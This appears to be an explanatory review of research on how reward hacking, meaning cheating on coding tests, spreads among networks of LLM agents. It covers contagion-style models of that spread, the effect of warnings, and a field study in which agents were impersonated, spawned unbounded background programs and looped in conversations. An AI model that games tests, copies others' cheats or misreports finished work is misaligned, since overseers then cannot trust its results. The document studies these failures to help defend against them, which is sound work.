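Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Even a good reviewer therefore did not stop all cheating. The experiment had no comparison group that saw an empty record, so we can't tell how much of the cheating came from seeing the rejected code. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better than labelling them, but Vaid did not test this.

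### Cheating on a new problem

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation, although the record for that problem was empty. Seventy per cent of them did so, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty.

The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39 and 32 per cent. The model's parameters never changed, so the habit seems to depend on the model having the earlier conversation in its context. Starting a new conversation for each task may therefore be an easy way to limit it.

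### Influence and similarity

When neighbouring agents both cheat, one may have influenced the other, or both may have responded to the same temptation. Agents with cheating neighbours can be much more likely to cheat even if no agent influences another. In an invented example without any influence, the problem leads half of the agents in one network of 256 to cheat, and nobody cheats in another network. If each agent has six neighbours, about 98 per cent of agents in the first network have at least one cheating neighbour. Across both networks, half of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheat, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the rest.

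Random assignment prevents this mistake. If a coin toss decides which agents see a cheat, those already inclined to cheat are equally likely to end up in either group. A difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must then come from seeing the cheat. Vaid's experiments with planted records provide a similar safeguard by using the same model and problems in every condition.

Real incidents have no such control. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, cite an investigation that found roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board during an intrusion by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat. It is therefore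 unclear how strongly the agents influenced one another.

Vaid's largest experiment has a milder form of the same problem. In 12 networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted correct code. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But Vaid chose only the first cheater in each network, so the agents' own behaviour determined which other agents had a cheating neighbour.

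On the first problem, in networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, 11 per cent of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. In each network, that was about 21 of the 191 agents that Vaid had not planted. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the 21 had probably never seen a cheat. Some may have cheated because they saw correct programs fail. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

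The share of cheaters then rose to 30 per cent over three more rounds, as we would expect if agents copied their neighbours. However, on a second problem none of 3,055 agents cheated, despite the planted cheater. The 2 per cent figure probably includes these agents, which would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to influence. Networks without a planted cheater would show how much of the rise came from that one agent.

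### When one cheat becomes many

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by the average number of people whom each patient infects. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to agents:

new cheats per cheat = contacts × probability of adoption.

Contacts are the agents that see a cheat before somebody corrects or removes it. Suppose six agents in a network see each cheat. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

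| Probability of adoption | New cheats per cheat | Expected cheats in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22, … |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4, … |

In the first row, each round has fewer new cheats than the last, and the total approaches 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5. In the second row, the number keeps growing until the cheaters run out of new agents to reach. They run out sooner in a clustered network, where a cheater's neighbours mostly see the same agents. Cheating may not spread even above the threshold of 1. With an adoption probability of 0.25, there is a 0.75⁶ = 18 per cent chance that no agent copies the first cheat.

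A developer can bring the product below 1 by changing either factor. Removing each cheat after three agents have seen it, instead of six, would lower the product in the second row from 1.5 to 0.75. Preventing the first cheat is harder in a large system. If agents spontaneously cheat on an average of one task in 1,000, a system that completes 1,000 independent tasks has a 63 per cent chance of at least one cheat.

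Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, derive a version for agents that learn from one another's successful code. Each agent reads *k* earlier submissions that passed the tests. When exactly one of them is a cheat, the agent cheats successfully with probability θ. When none is, it passes with probability *u*. If cheats are a small share *x* of the submissions, an agent sees one with a probability of about *kx*, so the cheats' share of the next set of passing submissions is about

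*kx*θ / *u* = (*k*θ / *u*) × *x*.

The share grows if *k*θ / *u* is above 1. Suppose *k* is 5 and θ is 0.1. On easy tasks, where *u* is 0.8, *k*θ / *u* is 0.63 and honest solutions replace the cheats. On hard tasks, where *u* is 0.3, it is 1.67 and the cheats take over, even though agents are no more willing to copy them.

Hu and colleagues tested this with chains of agents, in which each agent read only its predecessor's passing code. The cheating first came from a small model that had learned to cheat during training. In one type of chain, cheating by Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks increased along the chain even after that model had left, and the comments defending the cheat became more frequent and persuasive.

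Models differed greatly in how readily they copied cheating. After reading ten submissions from one of the sources, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9 per cent of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 per cent. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, OpenAI's models copied cheats and the Claude model did not, so a model's developer is a poor guide to whether it will copy. A model that rarely cheats on its first attempt may also cheat more on later ones. When GPT-5.5 failed a task and could try again after seeing the test results, it cheated in about a quarter of cases.

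### When warnings work

A warning can make agents less likely to adopt a cheat, depending on where the warning appears and what the agents have already seen. In one of Vaid's experiments with an unlabelled cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 18 cheated. In another experiment, one warning reduced the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

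After the same warning, 82 per cent of agents still cheated when the record had labelled the cheat "accepted", compared with 20 per cent when it had no label. An honest agent's note explaining why it had stopped, placed above its code in the record, made almost no difference. Vaid therefore recommends that systems run hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team, before any work is accepted.

Warnings were more effective in *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which studied ideas that lead agents to pass them on. In one setting, an agent with such an idea in its instructions tried to convert five others working on software. Support for whale conservation spread more easily than belief in the supremacy of AI, and a short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. The researchers had developed the ideas by repeatedly selecting the versions that spread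 best, so the results show what a well-designed message can do but not how often one would arise by itself.

The rule in Vaid's instructions gave no such protection, perhaps because an official label of approval contradicted it. Nothing similar contradicts a warning about persuasive messages.

### Agents among real people

Laboratory tasks leave out much of what agents encounter in real use. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents for two weeks in February 2026. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, control of their own virtual computers and access to Discord, a chat service. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers talked to them, and many tried to make them fail.

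In one case, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor controlled the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they relied on the owner's Discord account to check it, and that was one of the accounts the impostor supposedly controlled. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further evidence. If the email had been true, both would have been wrong for the same reason, much as copies of one model can all vote for the same wrong answer.

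The agents also passed on useful warnings. Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and to Mira, and it warned Mira, which had already complied. Mira said it would refuse in future. The researchers found no lasting entry about this in Mira's memory files, so Mira may not have remembered the lesson after the conversation ended.

The study shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The researchers looked for weaknesses, did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and had no comparison group of agents working alone. They also gave strangers access to the agents, against the software's security advice. Most of the agents' actions followed a human prompt, so the study provides little evidence about what agents would do to each other unattended.

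### Conversations that do not stop

In one of the study's best-known incidents, a researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer whatever the other posted and add a question. According to the original preprint of *Agents of Chaos*, the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The later version, which links to the raw logs, corrects the duration to about one hour, after which the agents stopped by themselves. The incident is therefore weak evidence that agents get trapped in endless conversations.

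When a researcher asked Ash to watch a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. An agent told to check email and reply when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly, because nobody had specified when to treat a message as finished.

Conversations can also be analyzed like contagion, by counting how many new messages each message produces. If two agents answer every message, each message produces one more, and the exchange continues until something interrupts it. If each message gets a reply with probability 0.9, the average conversation ends after 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 messages. In a group of three where everyone answers everyone else, each message produces two more, so the tenth round of replies would contain 1,024 messages. A limit on the number of replies prevents this even if no agent notices that the conversation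 has become pointless.
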